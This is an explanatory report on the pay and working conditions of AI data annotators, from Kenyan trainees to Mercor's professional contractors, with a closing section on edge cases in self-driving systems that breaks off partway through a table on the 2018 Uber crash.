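Many candidates never reach the paid stage, and averages of contractors' earnings leave them out. One Kenyan annotator described groups of 100 trainees in which only 30 got the chance to work. If the same share of 100 biologists got through, and each of those 30 had 12 hours of paid work, the whole group would earn $32,400 for 1,160 hours, 800 of them unpaid. That is about $28 an hour, less than a third of the advertised rate.

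Platforms don't always pay annotators for finished work. A Nigerian woman who joined Mindrift in January 2024 told reporters that she spent nearly three months on tests and waited another month for her first task. The platform later blocked her account, which held about $140, for breaking a rule it never identified. She has not received the money.

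## Why pay is low for some annotators and high for others

An annotator's pay depends mainly on the least that a competent person will accept for the task. If a vendor can find someone competent for $2 an hour, it has little reason to offer $20, even if the labels are worth $50 to the customer. Several features of the industry keep pay low for most annotators, but a few earn more because their knowledge is scarce.

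### Many people can do the work

Drawing a box around a car takes patience, good eyesight and an internet connection. Recruiting too many people costs a vendor little, because annotators on piece rates earn nothing when they have no tasks. Ephantus Kanyugi, who trained recruits for at least five platforms, told Pulitzer Center that Kenya once had more than 100 trainers, each required to bring 100 people a week into a training camp, or more than 10,000 recruits a week in total. Most received no pay for their first month's work. Perhaps ten in every hundred stayed, which would still have added about 1,000 workers a week.

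Good annotators aren't scarce when thousands of new people arrive every week, even though only about one in three Mechanical Turk workers passed COCO's outlining tests. Vendors therefore have little need to compete for them. Higher pay may not buy better work either. Kingsley, Gray and Suri's *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets* describes earlier findings that quality on crowdwork sites did not improve when pay rose. A client who believes this will offer only enough to get the tasks done.

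### Work can move between countries

A data vendor can find cheaper labour by opening a project to accounts in another country, whereas a clothing company would have to find a new factory. Dzieza describes annotation work moving from Kenya to Nepal, India and the Philippines within days. Kenyan annotators who hold out for more money are therefore competing with workers abroad, some of them in countries where other work has collapsed. Longreads' *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) summarises an investigation by Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández, who found vendors such as Appen hiring cheaply in Venezuela, the Philippines and Kenya.

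Governments also compete for the work. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta in that case because it wants outsourcing jobs.

Some annotation can't easily move to countries with lower wages because it depends on where the annotator lives, which is why some Americans are paid $15 an hour for it. Google needs people in Missouri to judge what someone searching in Missouri wants, and the Reddit emotion labels may be less accurate because annotators in India didn't know American slang. Competition between countries explains low pay best for tasks such as outlining cars, where the annotator's background hardly matters.

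### Buyers have power over pay

Economists call a market a monopsony when employers can hold wages down because workers don't readily leave for a better offer. They measure this power by the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage by which an employer's workforce grows when it raises pay by 1%. In a highly competitive market the elasticity is very large, since an employer who pays slightly less than its rivals loses nearly everyone. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimated an elasticity of about 0.1 on Mechanical Turk, which means that a client who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of its workers.

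Well-paid tasks may also be harder, so comparing them with badly paid ones can't isolate the effect of pay. Dube and colleagues used two methods to address this. They took a large set of tasks copied from the site, used machine learning to remove the differences in pay that the tasks' other features could predict, and looked at how workers responded to the differences that remained. They also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had set pay at random, so it couldn't depend on difficulty. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains, the study considered both whether better pay attracts people to a task and whether it keeps them working on it. Both methods gave similarly low estimates of how strongly workers respond to pay.

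A standard formula shows what such a low elasticity would allow. If a finished task is worth *v* to a client and the elasticity is *e*, the most profitable payment is

payment = *v* × *e* / (1 + *e*)

The client would pay 91 cents for a task worth a dollar if the elasticity were 10, and 9 cents if it were 0.1. These figures aren't estimates of what clients really keep. Many clients on Mechanical Turk are academics, who may pay more because they think it fair or need answers quickly.

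Clients on Mechanical Turk can probably keep pay low because workers struggle to find the better tasks among the many bad ones and can't tell beforehand which clients will reject their work. The platform has thousands of clients, so a lack of buyers doesn't explain this power. These obstacles also suggest that a surplus of workers doesn't fully explain low pay, since a surplus alone wouldn't stop people from leaving for a client that paid more.

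Annotation vendors have few customers. In the first half of 2026, about 91% of Mercor's revenue came from companies that make AI models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Sama, the outsourcing firm in Nairobi, relied heavily on Meta. When Meta ended a major contract in April 2026, Sama issued a layoff notice covering 1,108 people, WHIO reported. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* describes shorter contracts, shrinking margins, and suppliers with little leverage. A vendor in that position can hardly raise its prices, so it has little to pass on to its annotators. But Mercor also depends on a few customers and still pays many of its contractors well, so having few buyers lowers pay mainly when the vendor and its workers are easy to replace.

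### Contractors carry the cost of idle time

Annotation work comes in bursts. Suppose a project needs 1,000 hours of work one week and 200 the next. A company with 25 full-time employees at $15 an hour would pay for 2,000 hours over the two weeks, or $30,000. A platform that pays contractors the same rate only for the hours they work would pay for 1,200, or $18,000. If the contractors stay available for the other 800 hours, they do so unpaid. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes such platforms as a way to use a constantly changing pool of pieceworkers instead of employing large numbers of people.

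In theory, contractors should insist on a higher rate to make up for this. The American survey by TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union offers some support, since its few contractors reported higher hourly pay than part-time employees. But if more than 29% of a contractor's working time was unpaid, a contractor on the median rate of $20.50 an hour would earn less for each hour worked than a part-time employee on $14.60 with no unpaid hours. Idle time is also harder on some people than others. An annotator with another job may not mind a week without tasks, but someone who needs the money for rent may spend that week checking for new ones.

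### Secrecy makes the value hard to see

The vendors' secrecy rules cover even conversations with colleagues, Dzieza said in an interview with Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023). Annotators who follow the rules therefore can't find out that someone else earns more for the same task. If they don't know the customer or the product either, they can't judge what their work is worth. Code names also make it harder to embarrass a well-known company over what its annotators earn.

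No study has measured how much secrecy lowers pay. AI companies impose it on well-paid specialists too, so it can't be the main reason that some annotators earn so little. It probably does more to hinder organising, since people who aren't allowed to discuss their work find it hard to make demands together.

### Scarce expertise raises pay

Vendors have to offer professionals something close to what they could earn elsewhere. A surgeon who can earn $200 an hour in a hospital won't grade a chatbot's medical advice for $15. Customers can afford the higher rates because they may get more use out of an hour of expert work. They can use a lawyer's rubric to grade any number of memos, while a box drawn around a car labels only that car in one picture.

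Pay depends on how scarce a skill is rather than how hard it is to learn. Fluency in a second language takes years to acquire, but so many people have it that Mercor has advertised bilingual work at $10 an hour. A professional title doesn't guarantee high pay either, since rates for legal work differ widely between platforms.

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, expects expertise to become more valuable, writing in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. The post announced a $750 million investment in Mercor, so he had an incentive to predict growing demand. Pay could also fall if professionals become easier to find. Lawyers who lose their jobs, for example, would have worse alternatives and might accept less for annotation. Mercor was able to rehire labellers for less in 2025 after dropping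 thousands of them, which suggests that many had no better option.

### How the customer's money is divided

The Information obtained financial documents showing that Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, adds that about two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, gives a range of 60% to 70%.

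Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor pays for its own staff, recruiting and software out of this margin, so its profit is smaller. If the average contractor earns $86 an hour and that is two thirds of the price, the customer pays about $129 an hour.

Mercor has claimed both that it pays its contractors a total of $2 million a day and that it pays them $4 million a day. The two claims may refer to different months. Two thirds of $614 million, spread over six months, is about $2.3 million a day. By June, revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and two thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day.

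Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, as it grows and changes its mix of business. At 56%, contractors would receive at most 44% of revenue. If customers still paid $129 for each hour of work, contractors would get at most $57 of that. Mercor could also raise its margin without cutting hourly pay, by charging more or by selling more products that need little human time once they are built, such as simulated workplaces. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, which designs them.

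Sama's annotators received a much smaller share in the only contract with comparable public figures. Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling toxic text, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2, or 11% to 16%. Sama replied that the price also covered offices, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. The two companies' shares aren't directly comparable, because an outsourcing firm has costs that a platform avoids and take-home pay leaves out taxes. Still, workers whose alternatives pay little can end up with a small share of the price, however much the customer pays.

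### Is the pay fair?

Defenders of the industry argue that annotators choose this work because it is better than their other options. Anna, the annotator in Texas, preferred her work on Sparrow to a lower-paid job in a discount shop. The Egyptian workers surveyed earned slightly more per hour than the national average. If campaigners drove up wages until customers went elsewhere, these people would lose that option.

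This argument works only if annotators know what they are choosing. Someone who accepts a job advertised at $25 an hour hasn't agreed to a month of unpaid training followed by a dozen tasks. Annotators' alternatives are also often unclear, as with the Kenyan workers surveyed.

Critics reply that a deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative. If a boat owner demands a drowning swimmer's life savings for a rescue, the swimmer is better off accepting, yet most people would call the price exploitative. On this view, fairness depends on how the two sides divide the gains and whether one took advantage of the other's desperation. Simala Leonard, a computer science student in Nairobi who worked on Remotasks for several months, called the pay "totally unfair". Longreads reports that Leonard compared it with the billions that Google's and Tesla's self-driving programmes are worth and the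 developers' six-figure salaries. Fairwork (2025), a research project that assesses companies against minimum labour standards, likewise concludes that AI supply chains protect companies' returns while workers carry the risk.

The buyers' wealth gives the critics only limited support. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, but a valuation reflects the profits they hope for, not money available for wages. Developers, like expert annotators, earn high pay because companies can't easily replace them. The finding on Mechanical Turk helps the critics more, because if clients can pay far less than a task is worth without losing workers, low pay doesn't show that the work has little value.

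In a competitive market, raising wages above the going rate usually reduces employment. An employer with monopsony power earns more from each worker than it pays, so it could raise wages and still want to keep everyone, provided the work stays where it is. If a vendor can move a project from Nairobi to Manila, a higher minimum wage in Kenya alone may help Filipino annotators more than Kenyan ones. Annotation can therefore be better than a worker's alternatives and still pay less than the buyer could afford, but raising the pay may require rules that apply in many countries at once.

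### Lawsuits and laws

Former contractors sued Scale AI in California in December 2024 and January 2025, and Surge AI in May 2025. They claim that the companies misclassified them as contractors when they were really employees. California generally treats workers as employees unless the company can show that they are free from its control, do work outside its usual business, and have an independent trade. An annotation vendor will find it hard to argue that annotation is outside its usual business.

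Employees are entitled to a minimum wage and overtime, and often to pay for compulsory training, so annotators who won a lawsuit to be classified as employees could be paid for much of their unpaid time. But companies often settle such lawsuits, and a settlement compensates past workers without deciding whether future ones are employees. Vendors could also respond by recruiting elsewhere.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive takes a similar approach. If the facts suggest that a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Platforms must also have people oversee important automated decisions, such as blocking an account, and give workers a private way to contact each other, which could weaken the effect of secrecy. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The directive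 protects people who work in the EU, even if the platform is based elsewhere, but it doesn't cover an annotator in Nairobi who labels pictures for a German carmaker.

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, could set rules that reach further. In June 2025 its annual conference backed a binding convention on platform work and a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The convention would bind only the countries that ratify it, and countries that compete for outsourcing jobs have a reason to hesitate.

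Kenya's courts are considering whether a company is responsible for its contractor's workers. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook content moderator at Sama, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and a larger group of moderators followed. Their complaints include human trafficking, unfair dismissal, low wages and poor mental health support. They seek more than $1.6 billion in compensation, according to HapaKenya (2026). Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the cases to proceed. Another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

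These cases concern moderation, but AI companies buy annotation through the same kind of contract. If the courts hold Meta responsible, other customers will have a reason to check what their vendors pay. Otherwise, moderators may have trouble collecting any money, because Sama is closing. In November 2026 it told creditors that it was liquidating and blamed the lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Sama had also lost its major Meta contract seven months earlier. It isn't clear whether that or the lawsuits did more damage, so the liquidation is uncertain evidence that litigation destroys jobs.

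### Worker organisations

Organising has raised some annotators' pay. Google's search raters won a raise in 2023, and they had the advantage of knowing which company their work was for. Most annotators work alone at home, often for several platforms, and have no employer obliged to negotiate with them.

Annotators in Kenya have formed the Data Labelers Association to campaign for better treatment. 404 Media reports that its members' work includes labelling pornography and acting as AI companions in sexual chats. The association can publicise these conditions and connect workers, but it can't easily call a strike if a platform can send the tasks to another country the same day.

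Office employees have more options. German law lets them elect a works council, which management must consult on many decisions, and workers at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus have done so. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that a new international network, Data Workers United, cites these councils and the first strikes by content moderators in Spain as inspirations.

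More than a hundred people joined the network's online launch in late November 2026. The Distributed AI Research Institute and the Berlin group Superrr, which both campaign for data workers, founded the network with workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya and the United States. When one participant asked how to organise where no community exists yet, an experienced worker from Venezuela advised talking to others and collecting information. Over the next two years the network plans to offer training and support labour disputes, and it hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027. Its money comes from a philanthropic fund linked to eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, rather than from members' dues.

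## Tedium, sudden stops and monitoring

Victor, the Kenyan annotator who taught others new tasks over video calls, once worked for 36 hours without sleep, labelling elbows, knees and heads in photos of crowds. The work was repetitive and he did not know what it was for, but he kept going because tasks on Remotasks could disappear at any time. Many annotators also have to follow rules that go against common sense.

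These four burdens often occur together, but they have different causes, and relieving one may leave the others unchanged. For example, a lawyer who writes rubrics may find every task interesting and still lose the work overnight.

### Repetition

In 2019 Joe, who had been labelling driving footage, began running training camps for Remotasks in Nairobi. Fifty recruits arrived every two weeks to learn tasks such as recognising rooms in pictures from a robot vacuum cleaner. More than half usually left before the end. Joe told Dzieza that some people couldn't stay in one place for long, but also admitted that the work was very boring.

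The boredom can be worse for people who are used to creative work. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalist who anonymised images and flagged incorrect language for the vendor Invisible Technologies. She found the lack of creativity and the competition for tasks exhausting. An American who had five minutes for each fact-checking task on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she felt like "a factory worker for knowledge".

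It is unclear how many annotators are bored, but in one survey bored workers were more likely to consider their platform unfair. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI’s Somewhat Hidden Secret* summarises the survey of 934 people who worked on Mechanical Turk, a fifth of whom rated the site as unfair. Those who found their work boring were six times as likely to rate it unfair as those who found it more engaging. Dull tasks may make people resent the platform, or feeling cheated may make the tasks seem duller.

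### Rules that defy common sense

One annotator told Dzieza that the job meant thinking like a robot. Annotators have to answer questions that someone describing a photo to a friend could ignore, such as whether a shirt is red with white stripes or white with red stripes, what colour leopard print is, and whether a wicker bowl still counts as a "decorative bowl" when it is full of apples.

The rules may make labels more consistent, but annotators rarely learn the reasons for them, and some aren't sure what the rules are. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey of 160 American data workers, only 14% said their employer had made completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing, and only 13% said they had adequate training for every task they received. A fact checker in Florida described instructions that were revised three or four times in a row, wasting hundreds of hours of work.

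Experts can find it especially frustrating to set their own judgement aside. On Outlier, a reviewer with no business expertise marked down a business expert's work, and the expert had to appeal. Managers often advised people in this position to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing.

### Not knowing what the work is for

Remotasks gave its projects names like Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst. One task asked people to upload webcam photos of themselves with a blank expression, then with a grin, then in a motorcycle helmet. Some annotators learned more from the AI they were training than from their employer. Anna asked Sparrow what its purpose was, and it gave her a link to DeepMind's website. Several others asked a chatbot for its company's terms of service.

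The secrecy continued when vendors began hiring professionals. For the 2026 feature *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, many of whom knew the customer only as "the client". Some were so afraid of breaking their confidentiality agreements that they made up their own names for projects that already had code names, so "Raven" might become "Poe" on public forums.

Dzieza's 2023 article contrasts annotation with the anthropologist David Graeber's "bullshit jobs". In Dzieza's summary, these are jobs without meaning or purpose, which employers should automate but keep because of bureaucracy, status or inertia. Companies would like to automate annotation but still need people for it, and although the work has a purpose, the workers often don't know what it is.

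Annotation usually has a purpose, at least for the buyer, because models trained on good labels work better. Some of it is probably wasted, since a developer may buy data that turns out not to help. Whether workers know the purpose depends on the task. Victor couldn't guess why anyone wanted labelled elbows, but a search rater knows the ratings are for a search engine, and a lawyer writing a rubric can tell that a model will learn to write legal memos.

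Knowing more about the work doesn't always make it feel worthwhile. The annotator who labelled the emotions of people ordering pizza looked up the company, found that a 25-year-old billionaire owned it, and concluded that the job was a waste of life. In the American survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Victor, however, took up annotation because he wanted to help create a world in which nobody has to work. Graeber's label may match how some annotators feel about their jobs, even though buyers have good reasons to pay for the work.

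### Why projects stop without warning

Dzieza's 2026 feature explains why the work starts and stops. Suppose an AI developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry. It pays a vendor, which recruits chemists and has them write tasks until there are enough for a first batch. The vendor then pauses the project while the developer trains the model on the batch and checks for improvement. If the model has improved, the developer may order more data of a slightly different kind. The new instructions make each task take longer, so the vendor's cost estimate is too low, and it cuts pay or demands faster work. After the next batch, the developer may want only organic chemists, switch to another vendor, or decide that it has enough data.

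Vendors often don't know what work is coming either. A senior employee at one told Dzieza that developers tell vendors little about their plans, so a sale can fall through after a vendor has trained a thousand people for it. Joe had the same problem on a much smaller scale when he started an annotation business in Nairobi. He had no work for weeks because customers were still collecting pictures, and then he had to hire temporary workers to meet their deadlines.

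This rhythm explains why demand rises and falls, but vendors could still warn workers, pay them to wait, or recruit fewer of them. Prolific, another crowdwork site, tries to match the number of workers to the available jobs. The 165 people in the Mechanical Turk survey who had also used Prolific rated it significantly fairer. Prolific also requires clients to pay at least $8 an hour, so the shorter search for work may not be the only reason.

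People who can't predict when tasks will appear have to keep checking. Victor woke up about every three hours to look at his queue. In the American survey, 85% said they had to be on call when no tasks were available. Raymond and colleagues surveyed Egyptian workers, and about 41% of those who gave their gender as male or female looked for new work more than once a day.

The Egyptian survey also measured how much earnings varied over three months, by dividing the standard deviation by the average. The largest group had a result above 100%, as would someone who earned $60 in one month and nothing in the other two. The researchers counted months with missing answers as months without earnings, so they may have overestimated the variation.

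Sometimes a whole region loses its work. In late 2022 Joe's former students began to find their queues empty, and then learned by email that the Kenyan training camps were closing. In March 2024 Remotasks shut down thousands of accounts in African countries, according to Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own industry.

### The same problems for professionals

A former journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya applied to Mercor after AI had automated much of her work in content marketing. An AI named Melvin interviewed her by video and asked specific questions about her CV. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a job on condition that she install monitoring software on her computer. She wrote requests for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and rubrics. She enjoyed the work and began planning to save for a flat. Mercor paused the project two days after she started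 and cancelled it a few days later. The company offered her the next project at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later.

In an account excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Even back to back, the projects would have averaged less than two weeks each. Fowler usually found out that a project was over when the chat channel disappeared and she could no longer open the documents. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible.

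Professional work is often less repetitive than drawing boxes. In one kind of Mercor project, lawyers, bankers or consultants play the staff of an imaginary company and produce a hundred or more emails, forecasts and presentations for it. But qualified people also do simple tasks. Lindsay, an illustrator who had lost 85% of her usual work within a year, was one of about 5,000 people tagging the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project early and invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour. They could no longer message each other privately, and the chat channels for help were gone.

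Mercor told Dzieza that contract work of this kind can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That description fits the contract, but managers had told Lindsay's group that the project would last until the end of the year. People on Surge AI's platform may be dismissed without being told. They log in and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death".

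### Monitoring

Chris, who used to draft episodes of an unscripted television show, worked for Mercor, which monitored him with a program called Insightful. The program recorded what he did on his computer to the second, and prompted him to say whether he was working if he stopped typing for a few minutes. Mercor could deduct time the program classed as unproductive. Chris saw colleagues admit in the group chat that a task had taken them too long, and they were gone by the next day. He began switching the program off while he read instructions, and when he ran over the target time, he finished the task unpaid.

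If many people do this, the program's records will make tasks look quicker than they are, and managers who rely on those records may set even shorter targets. One retail expert's target fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She was supposed to write requests that a model couldn't handle, so she switched off Insightful, asked chatbots for ideas, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

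Vendors say they need the software to record hours accurately and catch this sort of cheating, because their customers are paying for human expertise. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI. But the retail expert turned to chatbots because of the time pressure, so strict targets may encourage the cheating that the software is meant to prevent.

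Other platforms rely on time limits and automatic flags. In the American survey, 69% of respondents were given an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Platforms had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, usually without pay. Outlier suspended one worker for three months over an unspecified breach of its rules, until a friendly manager stepped in. The worker suspected that software had raised the flag and that nobody had checked it.

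### Violent and sexual material

For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya. Most labelled data, and half moderated content. Of the 134, 89 saw graphic material as part of the job, including 60 who saw it every day. Those who saw more of it did not earn more, even after the researchers adjusted for hours and experience. The sample came from a channel run by a data workers' collective, so the share who see graphic material may be lower among Kenyan annotators in general.

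Exposure to disturbing material doesn't always cause lasting harm, and the evidence of harm comes mainly from social media moderators. Wilson and colleagues cite studies that found high stress and symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder among moderators. Germany's development agency, GIZ (2026), also lists anxiety, depression and insomnia, and notes that confidentiality agreements stop workers from reporting such problems. The annotators who tested Sparrow for DeepMind seldom reported that harmful language made the work worse for their well-being, but they worked with text and could skip tasks, so the result may not apply to people who have to watch violent videos.

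Some workers risk losing work if they refuse disturbing tasks. In the American survey, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. A worker at Telus who had seen videos of people dying and cats being tortured said opting out might leave no tasks. Employers offered no mental health support to 62% of respondents, and only 1% had a limit on the time they spent on such content.

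### What people like about the work

Many American respondents wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved, because they could work from home and choose their hours. About a third had a disability. One contractor had moved to online work after catching COVID three times in an on-site job, each time with worse lasting symptoms. Others fitted tasks around caring for their children. The Egyptian workers also valued working from home, but 83% of those who gave a main reason for using the platforms said they needed the money.

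Some annotators enjoy the tasks. Anna discussed science fiction and mathematical paradoxes with Sparrow, and its answers sometimes made her laugh. Lewis learned about programming in Python while he checked a model's code. He wished he knew more about how companies used his work, because that might help him make a career of it. The pay can be good too. One playwright told Dzieza about making $10,000 a month, and a journalism graduate earning about $35 an hour at Outlier told Nieman Lab that she had recommended it to her classmates, many of whom were still looking for jobs. She was hoping to find a full-time writing position.

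Satisfaction can also reflect a lack of alternatives. In the Mechanical Turk survey, people who depended on crowdwork for their income spent more time searching for tasks, had fewer breaks and felt more obliged to accept what they were offered than people who did it on the side. They still rated the site as fairer. The researchers suggest that these workers may have had worse options elsewhere, or none.

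## What an edge case is

An edge case is an input that an AI system or its labelling guidelines handle badly because similar inputs were rare or absent when people built the system or wrote the guidelines. Dzieza argued in 2023 that annotation is never really finished, because AI systems keep encountering edge cases.

The same input can be an edge case for one model and routine for another. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman describes an early vision system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. It had apparently never trained on footage of rain or roadworks, where raincoats and high-visibility jackets are common. A model trained on footage of building sites would probably have detected these people easily.

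An edge case can consist entirely of familiar things. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The training data may include plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but few scenes from which a model could learn to tell these two situations apart.

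### Rare on the road or rare in the data

Many definitions don't mention the system. *Edge case* (2022), from the British standards body BSI, defines the term as a rare but plausible value of one parameter in a scenario, such as extremely thick fog. This definition is useful for planning tests, but it makes thick fog an edge case for every car, including one that handles it well.

People in the self-driving industry also tend to use "edge case" to mean an odd event. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. Tech Brew adds that many robotaxi failures, such as those around school buses, don't count as edge cases because the situations are fairly common. Koopman disagrees. He counts anything with too few examples in a car's training data as an edge case for that car, however often people see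 it on the road. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) also defines such cases by the training data, because engineers can't list every strange scene.

*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) points out that a case is by definition no longer an edge case once engineers have identified and handled it.

Koopman argues that any mistake a self-driving car makes without an equipment fault is an edge case. *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation* (2024) uses a definition almost as broad, which includes errors caused by a model's design or training settings. These definitions are too broad for judging whether annotators will keep their jobs. If every mistake is an edge case, "there will always be edge cases" means only that models will always make mistakes, and labels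 can't prevent all of those.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo found a software issue that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on. The cars had apparently detected a reason to stop, so the fault may have been in deciding when to move again. Training on thousands more pictures labelled "school bus" might not have fixed that.

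### When the model fails and when the guidelines are silent

Some edge cases are easy for people and hard for the model. A self-driving car trained only on dry and wet roads has no basis for responding to a flooded one, but any annotator could outline the water. Because a correct label exists and the model lacks examples, more labels will probably help.

In other edge cases, the annotators don't know which label to use. If the guidelines define only "bicycle", some annotators will include a unicycle and others will leave it out. The *CAM2 Image Labeling Guidelines*, written for a computer vision project at Purdue University, count unicycles and tricycles as bicycles but don't count jet skis as boats. Until someone adds such a rule to the manual, paying for more labels only produces more inconsistent labels.

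A new rule that unicycles count as bicycles doesn't by itself change the model. If the model has seen few unicycles, it may still miss them, and annotators can then supply labelled examples.

### Problems that look like edge cases

A rare category may not be an edge case. Snowploughs make up a tiny share of traffic, but a model may recognise every one. When a model fails on a rare category, more labels usually help, if someone can find examples to label. According to Tech Brew, the robotaxi company Motional said in 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data its cars collect is useful, and it built a machine learning system to replace the manual search for useful data.

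Ambiguous items don't contain enough information for anyone to label them with confidence. In an image from a self-driving car, for example, a dark shape at the far end of a street at night could be a person or a post. If 100 annotators split evenly, asking another 100 won't reveal which it is. Their split can train a model to assign similar probabilities to both labels, which is useful if the car then slows down. But the car needs a closer view or a different sensor to identify the shape.

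When an item is wrongly labelled, the model may be right, as with the ImageNet sidewinder labelled as a horned viper. Someone has to correct that label, and labelling other snakes won't fix it. People can also give wrong answers while a system is running. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hit, but in this case asking a person made the outcome worse.

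When its environment changes, a model can fail on things it used to recognise. Dzieza mentions annotators who label food so that smart refrigerators can cope with new packaging. New packaging fits the definition of an edge case at first, because it was absent from the training data, but the failures it causes can be common and easy to notice. If a dairy redesigns its milk carton, the refrigerator may fail on every carton of that milk. A batch of new labels should fix the problem until the next redesign.

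Other inputs are difficult because someone designed them to be. *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (Schneier, 2017) describes research in which a few stickers could make a recognition program mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. An annotator would easily label the sign correctly. Training on labelled pictures of such signs may protect a model against those stickers, but an attacker can then design new ones to fool the retrained model. The developer therefore also needs other protection, such as a map of where the stop signs are.

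### Testing the definition

MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* shows a van with a lifelike picture of cyclists on the back. Image recognition software identified them as real. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the software is for. Purdue CAM2's guidelines tell annotators to label objects in pictures and posters if they look photorealistic, so marking the cyclists would be correct for a model trained on those labels. In a car, the same result could cause needless braking. Annotators could label printed cyclists separately, but a lidar can already detect that the back of the van is flat. The article's remedy is to combine several kinds of sensor.

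The magazine photo of women in dresses, which Dzieza got wrong in the Remotasks test, was presumably an edge case for the guidelines until an engineer decided that photographed clothes count. After that, the answer was settled, though newcomers often got it wrong. A model trained on enough examples would routinely label such photos correctly.

Dzieza expected AI systems to meet more edge cases in fields such as legal advice. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a new kind of fee is legal, and no court has ruled on it. A hundred lawyers could vote "yes" or "no", but the majority answer would only be a prediction of what a court might decide. Guidelines that require a yes or a no would be faulty here. Lawyers can still label how good an answer is, for example by giving points for saying that the question is open and setting out the arguments. Those labels would help a chatbot whose answers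 are too confident, but someone would have to revise them once a court ruled.

A person pushing a bicycle across a road raises both kinds of difficulty. Annotators who can choose only between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" may disagree until a rule settles the choice. "Pedestrian" is the sensible label for a self-driving car, because the person moves at walking pace and can change direction easily. A model trained on few such examples may still fail to recognise one.

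### The 2018 Uber crash

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own self-driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, the pedestrian.

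| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
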